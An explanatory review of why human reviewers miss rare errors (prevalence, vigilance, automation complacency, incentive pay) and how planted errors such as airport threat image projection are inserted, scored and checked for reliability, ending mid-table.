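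Sonar operators and people who monitor surveillance video don't choose when to move from one image to the next. If early quitting causes most misses, rarity should matter much less in their work. Becker and colleagues tested this online with 193 people, who looked for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw a series of still displays for six seconds each. Others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target.

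Rarity had about the same effect in both versions. Averaged over the two, people found 48.4% of targets when they appeared in 40% of displays or six-second periods, and 43.5% when they appeared in 10%. In a second experiment, everyone looked for both letters, one common and one rare. Half of the displays or periods contained a target, so people had no reason to search less overall, but they still found only 36.8% of the rare letters, compared with 41.4% of the common ones.

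Becker and colleagues suggest that reviewers look closely at an object only if its activation exceeds a threshold, and that this activation threshold rises when targets are rare. In their account, a quick impression of the whole scene gives each object a level of activation, which depends on how conspicuous it is and how much it resembles the target. When the threshold is higher, fewer objects qualify for a closer look. On a still image, the reviewer runs out of objects worth checking and stops early, so the quitting threshold falls. On a moving display, she lets more objects pass without examining them.

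This could also help explain why d′ changes so little even though people never look directly at many of the targets they miss. They may have judged those objects using peripheral vision and dismissed them for lack of evidence, much as they would with a stricter criterion.

The experiments don't test this account directly, because nobody measured activation or tracked participants' eyes. Participants could have produced the same misses by examining the same objects but demanding more evidence about each. They may also have looked away from the moving display for a while, which is a kind of quitting. The effect was only about five percentage points, so a real difference between still and moving displays could have gone unnoticed.

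Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, point out that a person who is unsure in an ordinary search can guess from prevalence, reasoning that an image probably contains a target because most earlier ones did. Someone watching a continuous display has less need to guess because they don't have to answer for each image. This may be why the target rate did not affect false alarms in their experiments.

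### Why feedback can increase misses

In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shifted more in studies that told participants after every trial whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback. The difference was almost one unit of g (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08). When errors are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that a clean item was clean, so the reviewer learns to expect no errors.

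Studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways, and the interval nearly reaches zero, so experiments that vary feedback within the same task are more convincing. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) adapted the earlier experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted coloured dots. Each person saw 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, one at a time, and judged whether each was blue. The dots came from a range between blue and purple. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots were from the blue half of the range, but only 10% of the remaining 400 were.

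With feedback, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue once blue had become rare, which is the usual low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more of them blue. Levari and colleagues had named this widening of a category prevalence-induced concept change, and had also found it when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. Lyu and colleagues found that d′ hardly changed in either condition of the dot experiment, so people mainly shifted their criterion, in opposite directions with and without feedback. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback condition first did not widen the category afterwards. They seem to have kept the stricter standard they had just learned.

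Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can observe about their own performance. Consider a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a cut-off at the midpoint. At 50% prevalence, she makes about 80 misses and 80 false alarms per 1,000 items. If prevalence drops to 10% and she changes nothing, she makes about 16 misses and 143 false alarms. With feedback, she learns that nine out of ten of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she becomes more cautious about flagging. Without feedback, she sees only that she used to flag 500 items per 1,000 and now flags about 230. If she doesn't realise that errors have become rarer, she may suspect that she has become too reluctant to flag and start flagging more.

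The same thing may happen in visual search. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments in which people searched for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. At the lower prevalence, the 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner on displays without a T. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in either measure, but raised more false alarms.

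Feedback isn't necessary for the low-prevalence effect, though. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and misses still tripled. But they announced before each set of searches whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, so participants had another way to learn that targets were rare. That doesn't obviously explain the results of Dewis and colleagues or Becker and colleagues, who also gave no feedback and still found more misses for rare targets. A person who finds a clear T usually knows it, so she can roughly count the targets without feedback, which she can't do with dots that might be either blue or purple. But Cox's participants also searched for Ts, so this can't be the whole explanation.

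The timing of feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of summaries given at the end of a block of trials, but all six comparisons came from one publication.

The reviewer therefore learns from feedback how common errors are, as well as how accurate she is. If someone tells her "correct" after each of 99 clean documents, she learns that she is doing well and also that there is almost nothing to find. Few workplaces could give feedback on every document anyway, since, as Lyu and colleagues point out, anyone who already knew all the right answers would not need a reviewer. Feedback on a chosen part of the work is more practical, and it can give her a different impression of how common errors are. For this reason, experimenters have tried giving feedback on planted errors, and even falsifying it to exaggerate misses.

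## Long watches, reliable systems and the incentive to check

A reviewer can start to miss more errors even when errors have not become rarer. She may have been watching for an hour, she may have learnt to trust the machine whose work she checks, or careful checking may not be worth the effort to her. These three problems tend to get worse when errors are rare, so they are easy to mistake for the low-prevalence effect, but they need different remedies.

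### Time on watch

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began studying why British aircrews were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His best-known test used a clock hand that moved forward one position at a time and occasionally jumped two. Royal Air Force observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their performance dropped after 30 minutes, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to that length, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024).

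Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025) that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call doesn't make double jumps more common, so rarity alone can't have caused the poor detection late in the watch. Similarly, fatigue can't explain why Wolfe's volunteers missed more of the rare targets than of the common ones in the mixed session, because they looked for both over the same period.

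*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, which reviews earlier research, says that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. If so, a 30-minute limit comes too late to prevent much of it.

An experiment from the 1960s varied both time and rarity. Every two seconds people saw a row of six disks, and in between 2% and 36% of the rows one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Klein and Feltmate report that people made more hits and more false alarms when the larger disk was common, and that both tended to fall as the session went on. Overall, d′ did not change with time. The criterion rose a little, and it rose more when signals were rare. So time on watch made people more cautious, and rarity strengthened the effect. (Klein and Feltmate describe people as more conservative when signals were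 common, but that doesn't fit the rise in both hits and false alarms.)

Other experiments found that sensitivity fell as well. Some early researchers thought that a slow pace mostly made people more cautious, while a fast pace also made them less able to tell signals from noise. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, the decline is also steeper when signals are faint or the task puts a heavy load on memory.

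A simpler possibility, which Klein and Feltmate trace to a 1963 review, is that people spend part of the watch not looking. Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, which give a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If she daydreams for a quarter of the watch and reports nothing in that time, her rates drop to 63% and 12%, which give a d′ of 1.5 and a c of about +0.4. She seems to have become less sensitive and more cautious, although her sensitivity and caution are unchanged while she is looking.

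### Watches at work

Some workplaces have adopted rules on breaks based on this research. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening. Yet they found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real work, and the results were mixed. A brief report on wartime radar operators described a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found none.

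In the baggage study, one group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes at a time. The other worked for up to 60 minutes and could decide when to take a break. Both groups detected the same percentage of the simulated weapons that the system added to their images.

The fourth study covered 148 radiologists in Norway. Over the first 100 cases after a break, their cancer detection rate fell by about 5%, and their false alarms fell by 19%. The researchers did not count cancers that screening had missed, so they couldn't calculate a hit rate.

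Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then examined a much larger set of records, in which 360 specialists read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Two specialists independently read each woman's images. Cancer detection did not change significantly as specialists read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Meanwhile, the share of women they called back for tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In one part of the study, the two readers worked through the same batch in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so the fall wasn't simply due to healthier women being at the end of a batch.

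These readers seem to have become stricter and quicker, much as people do when targets are rare. They missed no more cancers, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest this is because the readers had been calling women back so readily to begin with. When they became stricter, they mostly stopped calling back women with very slight signs, few of whom had cancer.

Despite its size, the study can't rule out a moderate decline in detection over a session. The odds of detection changed by a factor of 0.998 with every five further women read (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, the lower end of that interval would compound to a fall of about a fifth in the odds. The steady detection rate also doesn't show whether rarity had an effect. Only about 1% of the women had cancer, so the readers may have missed more cancers throughout the session than they would have at a higher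 prevalence.

The mammogram readers and the baggage screeners on the longer shift could rest when they chose, but Mackworth's observers had to keep pace with the clock. That may be why the decrement is easier to find in laboratories, although professionals at work also differ from volunteers in skill and in how serious a miss would be.

Even in the laboratory, people don't always miss more during a longer watch. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, people who watched longer stretches of security video were no more likely to miss an unexpected event. However, the extra footage was monotonous, and viewers may have relaxed during it and concentrated again when something happened.

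### Trusting a reliable machine

Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has proved reliable. The classic experiment on it comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). People steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse than the others at detecting its failures.

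When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the failures well with either kind of system. Complacency therefore differs from the low-prevalence effect, which appears even when people have nothing to do but search. It seems to depend on having other tasks that need attention, because people take time for those tasks from the one that appears to need no supervision.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail once in a half-hour session. People with several tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late. In *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that as the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and became worse at detecting its failures. But a more reliable system also fails less often, so the rarity of failures could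 have caused part of that result. The comparison between constant and alternating reliability is better evidence that people respond to how predictable a machine seems as well as to how often it fails.

It can be reasonable to check a reliable system less. A reviewer with other work to do should spend less time checking a system that is right 99% of the time than one that is right 80% of the time. Checking less becomes a mistake when she thinks the system is more reliable than it is.

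Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model this mistake mathematically. A worker with limited time uses an AI system on a series of projects, and can either put more effort into each project or complete more of them. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI always improves their joint performance, because she can safely move some effort to additional projects. If she overrates it, she takes too much effort away from each project, and over some range a better AI makes their joint performance worse. If she underrates it, performance still improves, but more slowly. The model describes an idealised worker, and Qi and Wang did not test it on people.

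### The price of a caught error

Even a reviewer who never tires and knows exactly how reliable the machine is may have no reason to check it carefully. Suppose careful checking costs her 5 cents' worth of effort per item and raises her hit rate from 30% to 80%. If her employer pays her a bonus for each error she catches, the effort is worthwhile only if

error rate × 0.5 × bonus ≥ $0.05

so the bonus must be at least $0.10 divided by the error rate. That is $1 if 10% of items contain errors, $10 at 1% and $100 at 0.1%. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss rare targets while trying to find them. This reviewer could find the errors but has decided, quite sensibly, that it isn't worth looking.

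Planting errors lets the employer offer a smaller bonus. If 0.1% of items contain real errors and the employer plants errors in another 5%, about 5.1% of items contain something to catch, and a bonus for catching either kind needs to be only about $2. This works only if the reviewer can't recognise the planted errors without checking. Otherwise, she could collect the bonus on those and ignore everything else.

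As AI systems become more reliable, employers have to pay more to keep people checking them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their research, says a rational firm may respond by delaying its use of better AI, accepting occasional failures without human review, or even choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The firm may do so even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best results.

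The summary also suggests using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. This would help because, in the bonus calculation, if all the errors fall in a known tenth of the items, the error rate there is ten times the average and a tenth of the bonus is enough. Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In the same calculation, halving the effort of inspection halves the bonus needed.

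Similar reasoning applies when a person can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If the effort of solving a problem herself costs a reviewer 5 cents, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 50 cents, she will accept the answer of an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than she is. Paying people extra to solve problems themselves does not reliably fix this. When Holstein and colleagues offered a flat bonus for correct independent answers, some participants chose to solve the problem themselves and then gave the AI's answer.

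Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises what the firm has to pay her.

### Paying for correct answers

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In their model, an AI proposes an answer that is wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses how much effort to spend on checking, and more effort gives her a better chance of correcting a wrong answer. The final answer is right with probability

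accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − hit rate)

If 0.1% of items contain errors, raising a reviewer's hit rate from 30% to 80% raises her accuracy only from 99.93% to 99.98%. To get 5 cents' worth of extra effort per item, an employer who pays for each correct answer must offer $100 per answer, and has to pay it on nearly every item. Random spot checks don't reduce the expected total, because an employer who checks one answer in ten and pays only for the correct ones among those must offer $1,000 for each.

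Yin and colleagues show that when pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p as the AI's error rate, p, falls. For any other rule that depends only on which answers were correct, and a risk-neutral reviewer, it must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). Reducing the error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/p by 100 and log(1/p) by 3. In the proof, effort changes accuracy by an amount proportional to p, so pay must rise more and more steeply, and without limit, as accuracy approaches 100%.

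The second result is limited because its proof requires one pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate could choose a rule to suit it, such as a prize for 1,000 answers without a mistake. The table compares this prize with other pay rules, using the same reviewer and an AI error rate of 0.1%.

| What the employer pays for | Smallest payment that makes effort worthwhile | How often a careful reviewer earns it | Average pay per item |
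|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct answer | $100 | Nearly every item | About $100 |
| 1,000 answers with no mistake | $155 | 82% of batches | 13 cents |
| Each real error caught | $100 | Once in 1,250 items | 8 cents |
| Each error caught, with errors planted in 5% of items | $1.96 | Once in 25 items | 8 cents |

Only payment for each correct answer becomes extremely expensive as errors become rarer. A bonus for each real error caught costs the employer an average of 8 cents per item at any error rate, because the bonus rises in proportion as catches become rarer. The proof by Yin and colleagues doesn't cover this bonus, because it depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as whether the final answer was right.

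Planting errors therefore doesn't reduce the average bonus per item, and the employer also has to make the errors and pay for the time reviewers spend on them. But the reviewer earns $2 every 25 items instead of $100 every 1,250, and a person who dislikes risk, or doubts that a rare prize will ever come, should respond better to small, frequent payments. The employer also knows the right answer for each planted error, whereas to award the prize for 1,000 answers without a mistake, someone would have to check all 1,000 again.

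Yin and colleagues propose planting errors too. They call their scheme "sentinel auditing", but it doesn't rely on auditing ordinary work, which is one of the methods that their proof rules out. For a random share of tasks, the employer forces the AI to give a wrong answer and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. If she doesn't mind risk, she increases her effort until

share of tasks with planted errors × bonus × gain in hit rate from a little more effort = cost of that effort

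The AI's natural error rate doesn't appear in this equation, so the bonus doesn't have to rise as the AI improves. An employer that can't alter the AI's answers can add tasks it knows the AI gets wrong, but Yin and colleagues warn that this may distort the mix of tasks.

They estimate that their full method, which also chooses which items to send to people, cuts the cost of labelling data by about 70% to 80% in two examples. But the reviewers in those examples were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as the model assumes. Real reviewers may also care about doing good work, or may not know the error rate well enough to calculate whether checking is worth the effort.

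In the model, effort never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the model also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who only has to flag items could collect every bonus by flagging everything. To prevent this, an employer who pays for hits would also have to make her correct the errors she flags or charge her for false alarms.

### When checking costs more than it saves

An employer shouldn't always want the reviewer to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works through the case of a short financial brief with nine figures. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. An error that reaches the client costs 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check is worthwhile if

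error rate × 600 > 27

that is, if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. This assumes that the check finds every error. If it found only half of them, the break-even rate would be 9%.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that another AI had drafted. Their instructions gave the cost of a lookup, the cost of a missed error and the drafter's error rate. At an error rate of 2%, about three quarters of the reviewers checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked every figure, and at 10% and above, all of them did.

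In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the instructions put the rate at 3%. The AI checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the instructions gave the true rate. Checking nothing was a reasonable response to a stated rate of 3%, which is below the break-even rate, so the harm came from the false rate. Lijo points out that the experiment is not direct evidence about people, who are rarely given such exact costs.

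A reviewer can also stop partway through a check, which Lijo models separately. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and repairing it takes another 10, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes. Each minute of looking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, so it is worth continuing as long as the chance that an unfound error remains is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

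| Briefs with an error | Best time to spend looking | Share of errors missed | Briefs that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 1% | Under 1 minute | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

This reviewer does what her employer should want, and she still misses a far larger share of errors as they become rarer. A rising miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer has become careless. The exact figures depend on how quickly a reviewer finds errors when she looks, and Lijo notes that the escape rate no longer stays constant under other assumptions about that speed.

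An employer has to audit a system's ordinary output to find out whether the system's error rate is below the break-even rate. If an audit of about 67 briefs found no errors, the employer could be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. Planted errors can't provide this information because they measure how well the reviewer detects errors, not how often the system makes them.

Planted errors can also make people check more than the work justifies. Suppose one brief in 200 contains a real error, and missing it wastes 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes and saves an average of 3 minutes. If the employer plants errors in another 5% of briefs and makes missing one as bad for the reviewer as missing a real error, she has good reason to check every brief in full. Those checks would be worthwhile for the employer only if each missed real error wasted at least 90 hours.

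## How planted errors are inserted, answered and scored

The idea of planting errors is older than airport X-ray screening. In a study of screener training, Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones, in the hope of making people monitoring radar and factory inspectors more efficient.

Software engineers use a similar method, called error seeding. They add known bugs to a program before testers examine it, then use the share of these bugs that testers catch to estimate the share of the original bugs the testers have found. Engineers do this mainly to estimate how many bugs remain, whereas an employer who plants errors in a reviewer's daily work usually also wants to keep her alert.

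The main example is threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. In 1990 the US Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of aviation security. By 1995 the FAA had a plan for testing TIP, *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995). Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the system would soon reach airport checkpoints. TIP is still in use, and in December 2025 the UK Department for Transport updated its list of approved images, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software*.

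### The procedure

A US patent filed in 1998, *Threat image projection system*, describes the software in detail. The steps below mostly follow it and would need only small changes for reviewers of text or code.

1. Build a library of errors with known answers. The FAA wanted at least 300 images of single threats and 300 of whole bags, with each threat shown from at least two angles.
2. Choose how often to plant errors, and of what kinds. In the patent's example, 30% of the projections are bombs, 20% guns, 10% knives and 10% hazardous materials, and the remaining 30% are images of whole bags.
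3. Pick the items that will receive a planted error, in an order that the reviewer can't predict. The software counts bags rather than minutes, so planted threats don't become more common relative to real bags when the checkpoint is quiet.
4. Insert the error without telling the reviewer. The software first checks that the threat fits inside the bag, since a large weapon in a small purse would obviously be fake. If it doesn't fit, the software cancels the projection and tells the screener, who may have glimpsed part of it.
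5. Wait for her answer. If she doesn't press the "threat" button within a set time, for which the patent suggests 6 seconds, the software records a miss.
6. Tell her the result immediately. She learns that she caught a planted threat, that she missed one, or that she flagged a bag in which nothing was planted.
7. Remove the planted error and make sure that someone has reviewed the real item.
8. Log the result under her name. Supervisors can read the reports, but screeners can't. If nobody downloads the data for 90 days, the machine refuses to scan any more bags.

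*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport where a screener who caught a planted weapon had to inspect the same bag again without it (step 7). The second inspection makes sense because the planted weapon could have covered a real one, or she could have stopped looking once she saw it. If she flagged a bag with nothing planted in it, staff searched it by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.

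A planted weapon exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it does no harm. A wrong figure planted in a contract could reach the client if the reviewer missed it, so the employer would have to keep the original figure and restore it whether or not the reviewer caught the error.

For checked baggage, the software can show a complete stored image of a bag, with or without a weapon. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that this doesn't work at a checkpoint, where the screener can see the passengers and their bags and would notice an image that matched none of them. The software there has to add a weapon to the image of a real bag. Someone can check complete images in advance and discard any that look wrong, but can't check how a weapon will look when the software inserts it at a random place in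 a bag that has just arrived.

### What planting does to prevalence

Suppose 10 of 10,000 items contain real errors and the employer plants errors in 500 others. Prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, but only 10 of the 510 errors, or about 2%, are real.

The table shows what happens if the reviewer catches 80% of both kinds of error and flags 2% of the correct items.

| Item | Number | She flags it | She passes it |
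|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 500 | 400; told she caught a planted error | 100; told she missed one |
| Real error | 10 | 8; told nothing was planted | 2; no message |
| No error | 9,490 | 190; told nothing was planted | 9,300; no message |

When a reviewer passes an item and no message appears, she knows only that she didn't miss a planted error. She may still have missed a real one, because a miss triggers a message only when the error was planted.

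Fobes and McAnulty based the case for planting partly on signal detection theory. A screener who never sees a bomb becomes more reluctant to report one, so she misses more threats, which makes them seem even rarer. Regularly planted bombs should keep her expecting threats and keep her criterion (the amount of evidence she needs before reporting one) low.

The formula for the best criterion indicates how large the change could be. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best c is about 3.5 at a prevalence of 0.1% and 1.5 at 5.1%. If she adjusted fully to the higher prevalence, her hit rate would rise from under 1% to 32%. She would catch about three of the ten real errors instead of almost none, and raise about 65 false alarms. Fobes and McAnulty argued that TIP must also make screeners better at telling threats from harmless objects, or false alarms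 would rise. When they wrote the plan, the FAA had not yet tested whether screeners would respond this way.

### Choosing the rate, the timing and the messages

A higher planting rate raises prevalence and produces more data about each reviewer, but it takes up more of her time. The table again assumes 10 real errors in 10,000 items and a hit rate of 80%. A "second look" is a repeat inspection after a reviewer catches a planted error.

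| Planted errors per 10,000 items | Prevalence | Share of errors that are real | Second looks | Items reviewed per 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% | 0 | – |
| 100 | 1.1% | 9% | 80 | 10,000 |
| 290 | 3.0% | 3% | 232 | 3,450 |
| 500 | 5.1% | 2% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 1,600 | 500 |

Airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser and colleagues, and the airport they studied aimed for 2.9%. Rechecking a bag takes a few seconds, so rechecking a couple of hundred takes little time. Rereading as many long documents would take much longer.

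Planted errors can be common overall while each kind is rare. If an employer plants targets in 5% of bags and a tenth of those targets are knives, planted knives appear in only 0.5% of bags. People tend to miss a rare kind of target even when targets in general are common, so an employer worried about one rare kind of error may need to plant that kind more often and the others less often.

Timing also involves a compromise. If every twentieth item contains a planted error, an attentive reviewer will soon notice and can relax for the next 19. Planting one error at a random place in each block of 20 is only slightly better, because once she has seen it, she knows the rest of the block has no more planted errors. If each item has an independent 5% chance of containing a planted error, she can't predict the next one, but about one in twenty of the gaps between planted errors will last more than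 60 items. The system described in the patent lets a manager adjust both the average rate and the amount of randomness.

Reviewers may also come to recognise the planted errors themselves. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and each weapon appeared in four images, taken from different angles, so the libraries held at most 500 weapons at a time. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. A screener saw 345 planted threats in an average half-year, or 2,760 over the four years of the study, so allowing for the replacements, she would have seen each weapon about four times. New images prevent her from memorising the library, but someone has to make them. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says that the company has supported the British programme for over 20 years and creates and manages its images.

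A short time limit can distort the score, because a reviewer who correctly detects the error but does so slowly is recorded as missing it. Lengthening the limit holds up the queue. For text or code, the employer could instead wait until the reviewer submits her decision.

The messages also affect how much the reviewer trusts her own suspicions. In the example above, she flags 598 items and learns that 400 of them contained planted errors. Of the other 198, only 8 contain a real error, so she could start to read "nothing was planted" as "false alarm". Buser and colleagues cite a warning that screeners who only see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they are told nothing was planted. The risk is greatest at airports, where real bombs are so rare that a screener may never find one in her career. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests, in which someone tries to smuggle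 a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, partly because these remind screeners that a bag can contain a real threat even when nothing was planted.

### What the log can and cannot measure

The log gives the hit rate on planted errors directly. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 has a hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If she catches 400 of 500, the interval narrows to 76% to 83%. The margin on each side is roughly

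1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

where h is the hit rate and n the number of planted errors. Ten times as many planted errors therefore make the interval only about three times as narrow. (The intervals above use Wilson's version of the calculation, which works better for small samples.)

An employer can combine this hit rate with the number of real errors caught to estimate how many escaped, as in software error seeding:

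real errors that escaped ≈ real errors caught × (1 − h)/h

If the reviewer caught 8 real errors and her hit rate is 80%, there were probably about 10, so about 2 escaped. With only 50 planted errors, her hit rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, so 1 to 4 errors may have escaped. Chance adds more uncertainty because there are so few real errors. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 80% will catch 8 out of 8 errors about one time in six, and 8 or fewer out of 13 about one time in ten.

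The formula assumes that real errors are as easy to detect as planted ones. If they aren't, planting more errors won't correct the estimate. If the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, then the 8 real errors she caught were out of 16, and she missed 8. The formula would still estimate that she missed 2, because the log would look the same in both cases.

Covert tests offer a partial check. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP results with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which someone had hidden a gun, bomb or other prohibited item in a bag. Screeners whose hit rate on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the hidden items, which was below their average hit rate on planted threats. That average reached about 90% in the later part of the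 study. If reviewers caught 79% of real errors and 90% of planted ones, an employer who relied on the planted rate and saw 8 real errors caught would estimate that about 1 had been missed, when about 2 had.

The airport's quality-control team chose the covert items and where to hide them, so 79% isn't necessarily the hit rate on weapons that passengers carry. TIP scores seem more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating what share of real weapons they would find.

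The formula is also useless when the reviewer catches no real errors. If a screener has never found a bomb, the formula estimates that she has missed none, whatever her hit rate. Her TIP record gives some idea of how likely she would be to miss a bomb, but it can't show whether she has missed any.

The log at a checkpoint also doesn't give a proper false-alarm rate. Hofer and Schwaninger point out that the system records every flag on a bag without a planted threat as a "non-TIP alarm", even if the screener has found a real gun. Buser and colleagues add that many of these flags are for bags that break other rules, such as the 100 ml limit on bottles. Researchers therefore can't use the log to separate a screener's sensitivity from her criterion.

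This matters because screeners differ greatly in how readily they flag bags. Among the cabin-baggage screeners Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the rate of non-TIP alarms ranged from 0% to 19%. If two screeners each catch 80% of planted threats, a supervisor who sees only their hit rates would think they are equally good, even if their true false-alarm rates are 1% and 19%, which would give them d′ values of about 3.2 and 1.7.

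Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording confirmed finds separately from other non-TIP alarms. For checked baggage, a simpler solution is to use the software to plant images of harmless bags too, and count how often the screener flags them. Half of the planted images in their study of checked baggage were harmless for this reason. An employer could also mix documents known to be correct into a reviewer's work, but she would spend time on each one with no error to catch.

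### How many planted errors an individual score needs

Employers use these scores to judge individuals. According to Buser and colleagues, EU rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP results fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. A competent screener could fall below the threshold by chance. If her true hit rate is 80% and the threshold is 75%, she has nearly a one-in-five chance of failing on 50 planted threats, but only about a 0.3% chance on 500.

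Psychologists measure this problem with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance due to chance)

Suppose screeners' true hit rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If each screener sees 100 planted threats, chance adds a standard deviation of 4 points, so reliability is 36/(36 + 16), or about 0.7. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as the minimum for comparing groups or getting a first impression. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9.

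Hofer and Schwaninger estimated reliability by comparing each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. If the scores reflected lasting differences between people, screeners who scored high on even days should also have scored high on odd days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven months. Correlations between successive periods were 0.32 to 0.58, still too low to judge individuals.

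Scores were much more consistent for the 74 screeners of checked baggage. Their scores on even and odd days correlated at 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Their planted threats were harder to find, so their scores could vary more, whereas nearly all the cabin-baggage screeners had scored close to the maximum. The checked-baggage system also always showed each bomb in the same place in a given bag, so scores depended less on whether a screener happened to get easy or difficult backgrounds.

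Hofer and Schwaninger measured data in months rather than in planted threats, and each half of the data had only about half as many threats as the full score. Splitting the data like this makes the full score look less reliable than it is. Psychologists correct for it with the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test k times as long as one whose reliability is r:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

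With k = 2, the seven-month figure of 0.33 becomes 0.50, which is still poor.

Buser and colleagues tested whether this formula works for TIP, using about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at the European airport. They paired each screener's consecutive responses, randomly split each pair between two halves, and correlated screeners' hit rates in the two halves. They repeated this 10,000 times for different amounts of data. The formula's predictions matched the results closely, so they could use it to calculate how many planted threats a screener must see in a half-year for her score to reach a given reliability. The brackets show the share of screeners who saw fewer.

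| Period | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
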